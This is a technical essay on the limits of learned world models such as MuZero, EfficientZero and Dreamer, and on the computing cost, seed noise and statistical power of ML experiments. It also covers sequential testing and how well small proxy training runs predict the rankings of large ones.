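The EfficientZero paper reports a mean of 194% and a median of 109% in its abstract and main table, but 190% and 116% in its discussion of the results. Both means overstate typical performance, because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for over 40% of the total. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. In some of the others it fell far short, such as Seaquest, where it scored 1,100 points against the human tester's 42,055.

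*EfficientZero V2* (2024), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, extended the method to simulated robots and raised the Atari median to 129% and the mean to 243%. For old data, it estimates values entirely from searches in the learned model. Early in training and for recent data, it uses real rewards, because the model's errors would otherwise directly affect the estimates. The researchers found that its lead over other methods narrows as the amount of data grows.

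BBF also learns from little data, but without planning in a learned model. It reached a mean of 225% on the same two hours of play, close to EfficientZero V2, although its median was lower at 92%.

Two hours of Atari play contains 100,000 actions, each followed by a new screen and possibly some points. If each action were one of Lin and colleagues' 45-hour training runs, the same number would take more than 500 years on one processor. The difference is much smaller if we count finished games instead of actions. An Atari game can last up to 30 minutes under the usual limit, so two hours could contain as few as four games. EfficientZero managed with so few games because it could learn from nearly every moment in them.

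### Where the learned model goes wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero learns something close to the real rules, as the Go result might suggest. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents in each of three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), the landing game Lunar Lander, and Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total reward that the model predicted with the total that the real environment gave.

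The model was almost exactly right for one or two steps, but its error grew steadily as the sequences got longer, up to the 5 or 10 steps covered in training. This happened even when the actions came from the agent's current policy, where the model should be most accurate because that policy produced the training data.

The model was less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. When He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of 4 actions, or 8 in Cart Pole, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was less clear in Breakout, possibly because the test sequences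 were too short for the policies to earn different rewards.

They then removed MuZero's usual guidance from the search. The search no longer used the policy network to choose which actions to try, and random play inside the model replaced the value network's estimates. This unguided search could still find good actions when it used the real rules, but with the learned model it worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

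These findings are compatible with the success in Go, where the policy network guided the search. He and colleagues found that the policy network steers the search towards familiar actions, which are also the ones the model predicts best. MuZero's model therefore works well as long as the search stays close to what the program already does. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to methods with extra training targets, such as EfficientZero.

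In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues offer a further reason why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. They trained small MuZero programs on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, and added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. The pictures became blurrier the further ahead the model predicted, and much more so in Atari, where small moving objects such as the ball in Pong faded away.

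The search partly corrects for this by averaging. If each estimate of an action's value is the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\delta_i$, the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

When some of a model's estimates are too high and others too low, averaging them largely cancels the errors. Guei and colleagues saw this in Go, where averages over 15 or 30 steps were more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, the model erred consistently in one direction, so averaging made no difference. More search improved play in both board games, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search used thousands of simulations. A model of ML experiments would face the same problem if it systematically overrated a certain type of idea. Averaging more of its predictions would not correct the error, and a longer search would have more chances to find the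 ideas it overrates.

### Learning from recordings

MuZero searches its learned model before each move, while the Dreamer programs train a policy on sequences of events that their learned models generate. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a planned series of easier tasks. Every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of real play, though an experienced human player needs only about 20 minutes.

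Dreamer's model also learns to reconstruct what the program observes. When the team switched off different parts of the training signal, the program turned out to depend mostly on this reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards. Relying on reconstruction is the opposite of MuZero's approach, and it lets the model learn from data that contains no rewards.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 went further, obtaining diamonds after learning only from recordings, with no real play during training. With a hundredth of the data, Dreamer 4 did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings. It also beat programs that only imitated the recorded players, so practising inside the model added something the recordings alone did not provide.

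This is the best evidence that a learned model can stand in for real trials during training. ML research also has recordings of a kind in its papers and experiment logs. However, the Minecraft recordings show the consequences of every action frame by frame, in a game whose rules stay the same, while an experiment log has one result per recipe. The recorded players also already knew how to play Minecraft, whereas a research group wants to find recipes better than any in its logs.

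### Outside games

DeepMind also applied MuZero to video compression. An encoder must decide how coarsely to store each part of a video, and these decisions interact because the whole file must stay within a size limit. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), MuZero made these decisions for libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder. At the same picture quality, the resulting files were on average 6.28% smaller than those made with libvpx's own method.

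Video compression is a practical problem with no rulebook for the search to use, so it is closer to ML research than chess is. But an ordinary computer can run a trial by compressing a video and measuring the size and quality of the result, so MuZero could practise on the real task as often as it needed to.

The robot tasks in the EfficientZero papers were simulations too. Wang and colleagues mention a controller for turning objects in a robot hand that needed nearly 100 million interactions, and note that collecting such data in the real world is slow and expensive. MuZero and its successors have searched without being given the rules in many settings, but in nearly all of them a trial in the environment itself took very little computation. Dreamer 4 avoided such trials during training only because it had a large stock of recorded play.

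### What ML research would have to provide

A program like MuZero needs to be able to restart from the same point and try something else. Atari games are so repeatable that Schrittwieser and colleagues began test games with a random number of idle steps to vary them. In MuZero's dynamics function, an action in a given state always has the same result, and the paper leaves random results to later work. Researchers can restart a training run from the same settings, but a new seed changes the score. The model would have to learn the average score, and estimating each average takes several runs.

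Frequent rewards also matter. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare, MuZero scored 0 even with 20 billion frames, compared with 4,753 for the human tester. An earlier program without a learned model scored about 2,000, so lack of data was not the only problem. ML research provides more frequent feedback, because every experiment returns a score and the training loss is visible throughout the run. But the loss readings from one run don't show how a different recipe would have done.

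The hardest requirement to meet is fresh data. MuZero played its training games with a network that was never more than about 1,000 training steps old, so when its style of play changed, its training data soon included results from the new style. This matters because, in tests by He and colleagues, a model trained only on the old style misjudged the new one. In research, the proposals also change as the easy improvements run out, and a model trained on last year's experiments would be least reliable on this year's ideas. Correcting it would take new training runs on those ideas, at full cost.

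## What an ML experiment costs and how noisy its result is

Keeping a model of research accurate requires new training runs, and two recent papers report what such runs cost. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments that used a total of 171,862 GPU-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and the experiments used an average of about 65 each.

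### Computing time per experiment

| Setting | Experiments | GPU-hours in total | GPU-hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a finished model run faster | 555 | 8,880 | 16 |
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 480 | 8,572 | 18 |
| Pretraining, Nanochat | 132 | 2,584 | 20 |
| Further training on mathematics | 280 | 10,432 | 37 |
| Pretraining, OLMo3-190M | 132 | 5,582 | 42 |
| Pretraining, diffusion language model | 661 | 47,592 | 72 |
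| Pretraining, Marin | 132 | 12,101 | 92 |
| Pretraining, Qwen3 | 132 | 15,447 | 117 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 149 | 60,672 | 407 |
| All | 2,653 | 171,862 | 65 |

OLMo3, Nanochat, Marin and Qwen3 are publicly available language-model designs, and the versions here have 100 to 190 million parameters. Costs vary widely even among models of similar size. Reinforcement learning on code, which rewards a 7-billion-parameter model for writing working programs, accounts for 6% of the experiments but 35% of the computing time. The median of the nine averages is 42 GPU-hours, or about $127 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Wang and colleagues assume.

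AlphaZero played 44 million chess games. Running that many ML experiments at 65 GPU-hours each would take about 2.9 billion GPU-hours, or a year on 326,000 H100s, and would cost $8.6 billion at $3 per GPU-hour. AlphaZero's games took about 45,000 chip-hours in total, less than 1/60,000 as much, on much slower chips.

Lin and colleagues, in a paper that shares several authors with this one, estimate the cost of training a research system entirely on real results. They assume reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposed experiments per situation, which makes 25,600 proposals. They estimate that each run, which trains a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens, takes 45 GPU-hours on B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. Running every proposal would then take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million at their price of $14.208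 per GPU-hour.

Their own experiments took much less, with the 300 they ran in advance using 4,223 GPU-hours, or about 14 each. At that rate the 25,600 proposals would cost about $5 million. This is still expensive for a single training method, but the difference shows how much such estimates depend on the size of the example model. Both totals leave out the cost of the language models that write the proposals and turn them into code.

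All these models are small by commercial standards. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times the computation. For *Signal and Noise*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained 20 models of a billion parameters just to measure how much scores vary between runs. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so by this rule each needed about 25 times the computation of the 45-hour example.

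*The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports the compute used for a larger model, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. The main training run took 276,480 H100 GPU-hours. Debugging and ablations, which are runs that test one change at a time, took another 161,280, or 37% of the total.

Experiments seem to take most of the research computing at the largest laboratories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than half of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest also paid for models that OpenAI never released, so the share spent on experiments alone is uncertain. The $8.6 billion for 44 million small experiments would have exceeded OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing for the whole year.

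### Waiting for results

Lin and colleagues chose their 300 experiments from a prepared library of ideas, so no experiment depended on another's result. The runs would have taken 510 hours, about three weeks, one after another, but with enough machines they could all finish in the time of the slowest run.

Suppose instead that a project has eight rounds, and researchers choose each round's experiments after seeing the previous results. On machines with eight chips, an experiment of 65 GPU-hours takes about 8 hours, so the project takes nearly three days. If the experiments are reinforcement learning on code, at 407 GPU-hours each, the project takes 17 days. Buying more machines allows more experiments in each round, but the eight rounds must still run one after another.

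Each training run is a long series of dependent steps. The language models in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) went through 143,000 updates, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Additional chips can divide the work within an update, although they also spend more time exchanging results. They cannot start an update until the previous one has finished. Chess moves also have to be made in sequence, but AlphaZero finished a whole game in seconds.

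### Noise from the seed

Van der Wal and colleagues studied seed noise by training ten copies of each of five models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The copies used the same code, settings and training text, and differed only in their initial weights and the shuffled order of that text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds.

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, training loss suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped, finishing well below that of the other eight. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes stood out in this way. A researcher who tried a new recipe at 410 million parameters with a single seed could have gotten a bad run and blamed the recipe. Ten runs are too few to tell how common such failures are, but they show that a standard deviation can be a poor summary of seed noise, because most repeats may agree closely while an occasional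 one fails badly.

Models with similar average scores can also disagree on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four equally popular answers, that means two models trained from the same recipe agree about 63% of the time.

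Measuring seed noise directly takes many training runs, so *Signal and Noise* tests whether it can be estimated from how much scores fluctuate during a single run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. The researchers compared fluctuation within a run with the spread among ten models that differed in their initial weights and another ten that differed in the order of their training data. Benchmarks that fluctuated more within a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

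The estimate uses checkpoints that a training run often saves anyway. Five are enough for a rough figure on almost every benchmark, while a figure within 20% of the true one takes about 20. A correlation across benchmarks shows which ones are noisy, but the noise within a run and the noise between seeds may still differ in size. Averaging a run's last checkpoints removes much of the fluctuation within that run, but if an unlucky seed has lowered all their scores, the average will be low too.

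Estimates of noise from a few repeats are themselves unreliable. Wang and colleagues trained each of their five reference models for ordinary pretraining three times and found standard deviations of 0.0034 to 0.0057 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Lin and colleagues, also with three runs each, report 0.0007 to 0.0056 on the same scale. In two of their tasks, which use the same 153-million-parameter OLMo-3 model, the standard deviation was 0.0011 with 2 billion tokens of text and 0.0056 with 4 billion. If the noise follows a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate, so this fivefold difference may be mostly due to chance.

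### Noise from the test and from the implementation

A finished model can also get different scores on the same test, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Scores vary most on small tests. AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers often use to test reasoning, has 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues repeatedly evaluated the same models on small reasoning tests, without retraining them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points.

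Sampling several answers to each question reduces this part of the noise. If $s_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation from retraining the model, $s_{\text{answer}}$ the standard deviation from sampling one answer per question, and $k$ the number of answers per question, then the total variance is

$$s^2 = s_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{answer}}^2}{k}$$

In their mathematics experiments, Wang and colleagues used 60 AIME problems and 32 answers to each. They retrained and tested the reference model 21 times and found a standard deviation of 0.586 percentage points, far below the spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues found in single evaluations. But beyond some point, more answers per problem barely reduce the noise, because $s_{\text{train}}$ does not depend on $k$.

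The choice of questions adds another uncertainty, because a model can be better on 60 particular problems without being better at mathematics. Giving both models the same questions removes some of this noise, since a hard question is hard for both. But much of it remains, because the kappa is only 0.5 even between models that differ only in the seed. Larger tests help only if their questions are sound. *Signal and Noise* ranks the subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by how clearly they separate models relative to the noise. An earlier check had found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and 10 of them are among the 20 lowest in the ranking.

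Some differences come from the software and hardware. Wang and colleagues measured the speed of one unchanged model on separate machines and found a standard deviation of 0.56 tokens per second over four runs. The effect of changing the seed also depends on the software. The software behind *PolyPythias* shuffles documents before joining them into training sequences, so a new seed changes both the contents of the sequences and their order. Shuffling finished sequences instead would produce less variation between seeds.

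Repeating an experiment doesn't average out a mistake in the code, because the mistake pushes every repeat in the same direction. If an automated system implements a good idea incorrectly, running ten more seeds will only make the researchers more confident that the idea fails. Chess programs can have bugs too, but the code that applies the rules hardly ever changes, whereas almost every ML experiment needs some new code.

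### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher who knows the size of the noise can calculate how many runs it takes to compare two options. Suppose each option gets $n$ runs, the results for each have standard deviation $s$, and one option is truly better by $d$. As in the optimizer example, the standard error of the measured difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

The test declares a difference when the measured one exceeds $z_a$ standard errors. With $z_a = 1.96$, it wrongly declares a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good options. To detect a true gain reliably, the gain has to lie some way above this threshold, or bad luck will too often push the measured difference below it. For an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power, the distance is $z_b = 0.84$ standard errors. The requirement is therefore

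$$d = (z_a + z_b)\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2(z_a + z_b)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

The factor $2(z_a + z_b)^2$ is about 15.7. With a spread of 0.002 and a true gain of 0.001, $s^2/d^2$ is 4 and each option needs 63 runs. At 65 GPU-hours per run, comparing two options takes about 8,200 GPU-hours and costs nearly $25,000. In the optimizer example, the noise was also twice the gain, but with 32 runs per side the true gain was only just at the threshold, so about half of all such tests would have missed it.

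The next table applies the formula to the noise that Wang and colleagues measured, with the average cost of an experiment in each setting.

| Setting | Spread between runs | True gain | Runs per option | GPU-hours for both options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 0.00544 | 0.010 | 5 | 180 |
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 0.00544 | 0.005 | 19 | 680 |
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 0.00544 | 0.001 | 465 | 16,600 |
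| Further training on mathematics | 0.586 points | 1 point | 6 | 450 |
| Further training on mathematics | 0.586 points | 0.5 points | 22 | 1,640 |

Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the computing time needed. Detecting an improvement of 0.001 on the OLMo3-100M model would take nearly twice the computing time the team spent on all 480 of its experiments with that model. The formula assumes bell-shaped noise and a known spread, so occasional failures like those in *PolyPythias* would raise the numbers. The estimates in rows with only a few runs are slightly too low in any case. Because $n$ depends on the square of $s$, misestimating the spread by a factor of two changes $n$ by a factor of four.

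Researchers can reduce these numbers without better equipment. A group that tests many changes against one reference recipe can measure the reference thoroughly once and reuse the result. If the reference score is almost exact, a new change needs only about half as many runs, 32 instead of 63 in the first example. Using the same seed for both options, as Akhtar and colleagues did in their optimizer study, helps to the extent that a seed that raises one option's score also raises the other's. This works less well for changes to the model's design, since the two versions may not start with matching weights.

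Testing many ideas at once makes noise more misleading. Suppose a team tests sixteen changes once each, none of which has any effect, and picks the one with the highest score. On average, the winner will look 1.77 standard deviations better than it is. With the OLMo3-100M spread, that is a false gain of almost 0.01, as large as a true gain that takes five runs per option to detect. The usual remedy is to rerun the winner with new seeds and ignore its original score.

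Noise slows research more when the remaining gains are small. When Lin and colleagues tested their trained system on ordinary language models, about half of its proposals beat the reference by more than two standard deviations of seed noise. One run is often enough to detect gains of that size. For one NanoChat model, however, the gains were hardly larger than the noise, whichever system proposed the changes. A research group that has already found the large improvements in a recipe would usually be looking for gains this small.

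### How Stockfish tests its changes

Research on chess programs has an even worse ratio of noise to gain. Developers of Stockfish submit each proposed change to a public system called Fishtest, where the new version plays the current one on computers lent by volunteers. Many of the improvements are worth only a few Elo points. An advantage of 2 Elo gives an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2/400}} \approx 0.5029$$

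per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. The gain to detect is therefore 0.29 percentage points above an even score.

If 60% of the games are draws, a single game has a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, or 110 times the gain. Each game measures both versions at once, so the factor of 2 drops out of the formula:

$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2 s^2}{d^2} \approx 95{,}000 \text{ games}$$

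With no draws, the test would take about 237,000 games. Stockfish's developers can run tests this large because a fast test game takes roughly half a minute. The 95,000 games take about 800 hours on one ordinary processor core, or less than an hour on a thousand cores.

The ML comparison with a spread of 0.002 and a gain of 0.001 needs only 126 runs, over 700 times fewer trials, but each run occupies an expensive chip for 65 hours. Stockfish has improved through a long series of changes, each too small to detect in an ordinary number of games. An ML group looking for equally small improvements would usually have to give up on measuring them one at a time.

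### Stopping a test early

Fishtest usually needs fewer games than the formula suggests, because it doesn't fix the number in advance. It uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence as the results come in and stops once they are clear enough. The same method works for training runs. Let $x_i$ be the difference in score between the $i$th run of the new option and the $i$th run of the old one. After $k$ pairs, the test calculates

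$$L_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{d}{2s^2}\left(x_i - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

$L_k$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are if the true gain is $d$ than if it is zero. A pair raises $L_k$ if it favours the new option by more than $d/2$ and lowers it if the margin is less. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the researcher accepts the change when $L_k$ reaches 2.94, rejects it at −2.94 and otherwise runs another pair.

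With the same spread of 0.002 and gain of 0.001, a test of fixed length needs 87 runs per option to keep both error rates at 5%. The sequential test needs about 42 on average if the true gain is either 0.001 or zero, though it can sometimes run longer than 87. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every pair and stopping at the first success raises the false-positive rate above 5%, because each extra test is another chance to mistake noise for a gain. The rule in *AutoScientists*, which accepts large gains at once and reruns small ones, saves runs in a similar way but without a calculated error rate.

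Running the pairs one after another saves computation but takes longer. If each run takes 8 hours and the researcher waits for each pair to finish before starting the next, 42 pairs take two weeks. A group with enough machines could run all 87 pairs at once and finish in 8 hours, using about twice as much computation. Running the pairs in batches is a compromise. Stockfish's developers hardly face this choice, because each game takes only half a minute.

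A researcher can also stop a single training run early if it looks unpromising. *Signal and Noise* tests how well models' rankings partway through training match their final rankings. Ranking models by a moving average of their recent checkpoint scores almost always matched the final ranking better than using the latest score alone. Averaging therefore makes early stopping more reliable without extra training, although models that finish close together remain hard to separate before the end.

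Van der Wal and colleagues found a limit to early stopping when they tried to predict which seeds would do well. They grouped each run's checkpoints into five states using statistics of the model's weights, such as their size and variance, and predicted final accuracy from the time spent in each state. The two failed runs entered one of the states too soon, long before their test scores fell. But a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so stopping then would have saved at most 16% of the run. The evidence is thin, because the prediction for the largest model is based on ten runs and mostly separates the two failures from the rest. Differences between recipes can be larger than differences between seeds and may show up sooner.

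Changing the measure can save more compute than stopping early. Most benchmarks count an answer as right or wrong, so a small improvement often leaves the score unchanged. *Signal and Noise* also scores models by how much probability they give to the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. To compare the two measures, it divides the spread of scores among different models by the noise within a run. For billion-parameter models, switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. The switch is especially useful for small models, which solve too few of these problems for a count of right answers to be informative. But a model's score can improve because it gives the correct answer more probability, even if it would still write a wrong one.

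## How well small proxy runs predict large ones

A research group can train 100 models of 100 million parameters, or about 60,000 models of 4 million, with the computation needed to train a single model of 1 billion, if every model gets the same number of training tokens per parameter. The group can use these small proxy runs to test more ideas or to repeat each test.

A proxy run measures which option is better for a small model, but a different option may be better for a large one. This error is a bias, so averaging over more seeds does not remove it.

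### Two recipes whose curves cross

Suppose the losses of two training recipes, A and B, fall with computation $C$ as follows, where $C = 1$ is a proxy run and $C = 10{,}000$ is a full-scale run:

$$L_A = 2 + C^{-0.05} \qquad L_B = 2 + 1.01\,C^{-0.052}$$

B starts out slightly worse but improves slightly faster.

| Computation | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.010 | A |
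| 100 | 2.794 | 2.795 | A |
| 1,000 | 2.708 | 2.705 | B |
| 10,000 | 2.631 | 2.626 | B |

The curves cross at about 145 times the proxy's computation. If seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.010, a researcher who runs each recipe once at proxy scale will wrongly pick A about 76% of the time. Running each recipe ten times raises the chance of this mistake to nearly 99%.

If $d_{\text{proxy}}$ and $d_{\text{full}}$ are the true gaps between the recipes at the two scales, $s$ is the noise and $n$ is the number of proxy runs per recipe, then the proxy's estimate of the full-scale gap has a mean squared error of

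$$(d_{\text{proxy}} - d_{\text{full}})^2 + \frac{2s^2}{n}$$

The square root of this is 0.021 with one run per recipe and 0.016 with ten. It cannot fall below 0.015, because the first term does not depend on $n$. The usefulness of proxy runs therefore depends on how often real options change rank between small and large scale, which researchers can find out only by training the rejected options at full scale too.

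### Choosing between 25 sets of training text

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small runs predict large ones for different pretraining data. The 25 corpora (large collections of text) differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered or deduplicated. The team trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio.

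The true ranking orders the corpora by the billion-parameter models' accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of corpus pairs that a proxy puts in the same order as this ranking. Guessing would get half of the 300 pairs right.

Models of 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly. Each used about 2% of the computation of a target model, so testing all 25 corpora this way takes about half the computation of one target run. Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of computation. A partly trained larger model predicted the ranking as well as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same computation.

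The results varied greatly between benchmarks. Proxies could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with 100,000 times less computation than the target models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were not much better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models.

It is unclear how many of the 20% of predictions that were wrong come from curves that cross. For some corpora, repeated billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks, so even the true ranking is uncertain where two corpora are close. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the high decision accuracy that crossings are fairly uncommon, but the measured curves often crossed, and they could not easily separate real crossings from noise.

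Decision accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though confusing two nearly identical corpora does little harm and choosing a bad corpus over a good one could waste a large training run. An 80% score is therefore probably good enough for discarding weak corpora, but it is less reliable for choosing the best of several strong ones.

### Better measures for small models

Small proxy runs can also rank training corpora better when models are scored by the probability they give the correct answer instead of by accuracy. *Signal and Noise* found that this probability separated models more clearly. If a better corpus raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 5% to 10% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, accuracy does not register the improvement because the model still prefers the wrong answer.

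Magnusson and colleagues scored the proxies by the average probability they assigned to the correct answer, and used these scores to predict the target models' accuracy. Proxies using 0.01% of the target's computation ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly on several benchmarks, including the broad knowledge test MMLU and the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval. On the programming tests, the proxies' accuracy had barely predicted the ranking. For many benchmarks, the probabilities either separated the corpora more widely or varied less between seeds than accuracy did.

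Neither measure predicted accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks much better than chance. When a proxy used more than about a tenth of the target's computation, plain accuracy tended to become the better predictor, and the probability measure sometimes got worse.

Reasoning tests are harder still. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy trended in the wrong direction, while that of larger models improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, never asks the proxy to solve the problem. A much stronger model writes out a solution, and rBridge measures how much probability the proxy gives to each token of it, with the score

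$$-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(\text{token}) \times w(\text{token})$$

where a lower score is better. The weight $w$ depends on how confident the stronger model was in that token, so that a step in the argument counts for more than a line break. Writing the solutions costs under $10 per benchmark.

Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the DataDecide corpora with proxies of 3.7 million to 97.9 million parameters. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% and matched the accuracy of older measures with 100.2 to 733.4 times less computation. These savings were measured on two fairly easy benchmarks, because results on the harder ones were too noisy even for the billion-parameter target models.

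For harder tests, the researchers compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one as both trained on increasing amounts of the same corpus. Across six benchmarks, the small model's rBridge scores explained on average 87% of the variation in the large model's results, compared with 30% for the small model's own benchmark scores. Leaving out the weights lowered the figure only from 87.4% to 86.7%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the written solutions.

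That experiment shows that the small model's score follows the large model's progress, which is easier than ranking different corpora. The researchers compared corpora at a larger scale only once, with two corpora and 7-billion-parameter models. rBridge ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks, but on one it predicted 54.3% accuracy when the true figure was 44.6%.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use the proxy to score written solutions, but with 80 different measures. The best one on DataDecide was how often the solution's next token was among the proxy's five most probable tokens, with common tokens counting for more. With 4-million-parameter proxies, which used about 1/100,000 of the target's computation, this measure ranked more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly. Ranking corpora by the proxies'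 benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's computation, roughly 10,000 times as much, to do as well.

With proxy runs this small, a team could test all 25 corpora using about 1/4,000 of the compute of one target run. But the 85% comes from the best of 80 measures, chosen on the same 25 corpora it ranks. As with picking the best of sixteen single runs, some of its lead is probably luck, and the measure may do worse on new corpora.

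The best measure also depends on the decision, and one that is good for choosing training data can evidently be poor for choosing between models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 finished models from different families on difficult reasoning tests, where rBridge's rank correlation with the true order was only 0.33. Their best single measure, selected using other tests, reached 0.54. A combination of all 80 measures, also fitted on other tests, reached 0.81.

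### How the learning rate changes the ranking

DataDecide trained models of the same size with the same settings on every corpus, but in practice a company tunes the settings to its chosen corpus before a full-scale run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore argue that a proxy should predict which corpus will be best after the settings are tuned for each one.

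Researchers found that a small change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets produced the better model. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. DCLM produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did at a slightly higher one.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

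$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, h$$

Here $g$ measures how well the step direction, which comes from the training text, aligns with the direction that lowers the validation loss. The $h$ term reflects the curvature of the loss, which can make a large step overshoot.

Suppose corpus P has $g = 1.0$ and $h = 20$, while corpus Q has $g = 0.9$ and $h = 5$. At a learning rate of 0.001, P lowers the loss by 0.00099 and Q by 0.00090, so P looks better. At 0.05, P lowers it by 0.025 and Q by 0.039, so Q looks better. The ranking changes because the curvature term grows with the square of the learning rate. It is negligible at 0.001 but large enough at 0.05 to put Q ahead.

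Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore propose training proxies with a very small learning rate. They tested this on 23 corpora in a project of more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger target models separately for each corpus. At standard learning rates, such as 0.0003, the rank correlation between proxies and tuned targets was below 0.75. At much smaller rates, it was above 0.92 for all three proxy model families. If the scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to ranking roughly 78% and 88% of pairs of corpora correctly.

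The researchers also calculated how much worse the final model would be if a team tested only the proxy's top few corpora at full scale. With standard learning rates and a short list, the loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best corpus, far more than the seed noise in most of the experiments described earlier.

A small model trained at a tiny learning rate can rank corpora well even though it has barely learned anything. Its result depends mostly on $g$, which reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text, as the network represents them. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that this ordering of corpora stays much the same as models grow. They also proved that the method works for wide random-feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer learns. For real language models, the evidence is experimental and stops at 1 billion parameters.

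The method rewards similarity to the validation text, so that text has to represent what the developers want the model to do well. The method also suits decisions about data better than decisions about optimizers. A researcher comparing optimizers wants to know how well each one handles large steps through a curved loss, and a tiny learning rate would hide most of that difference.

### Gains that shrink with scale

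An optimizer's advantage on small models can shrink on larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. The developers of many of these had reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. The speed-up is the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative needs. After careful tuning, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models of 1.2 billion.

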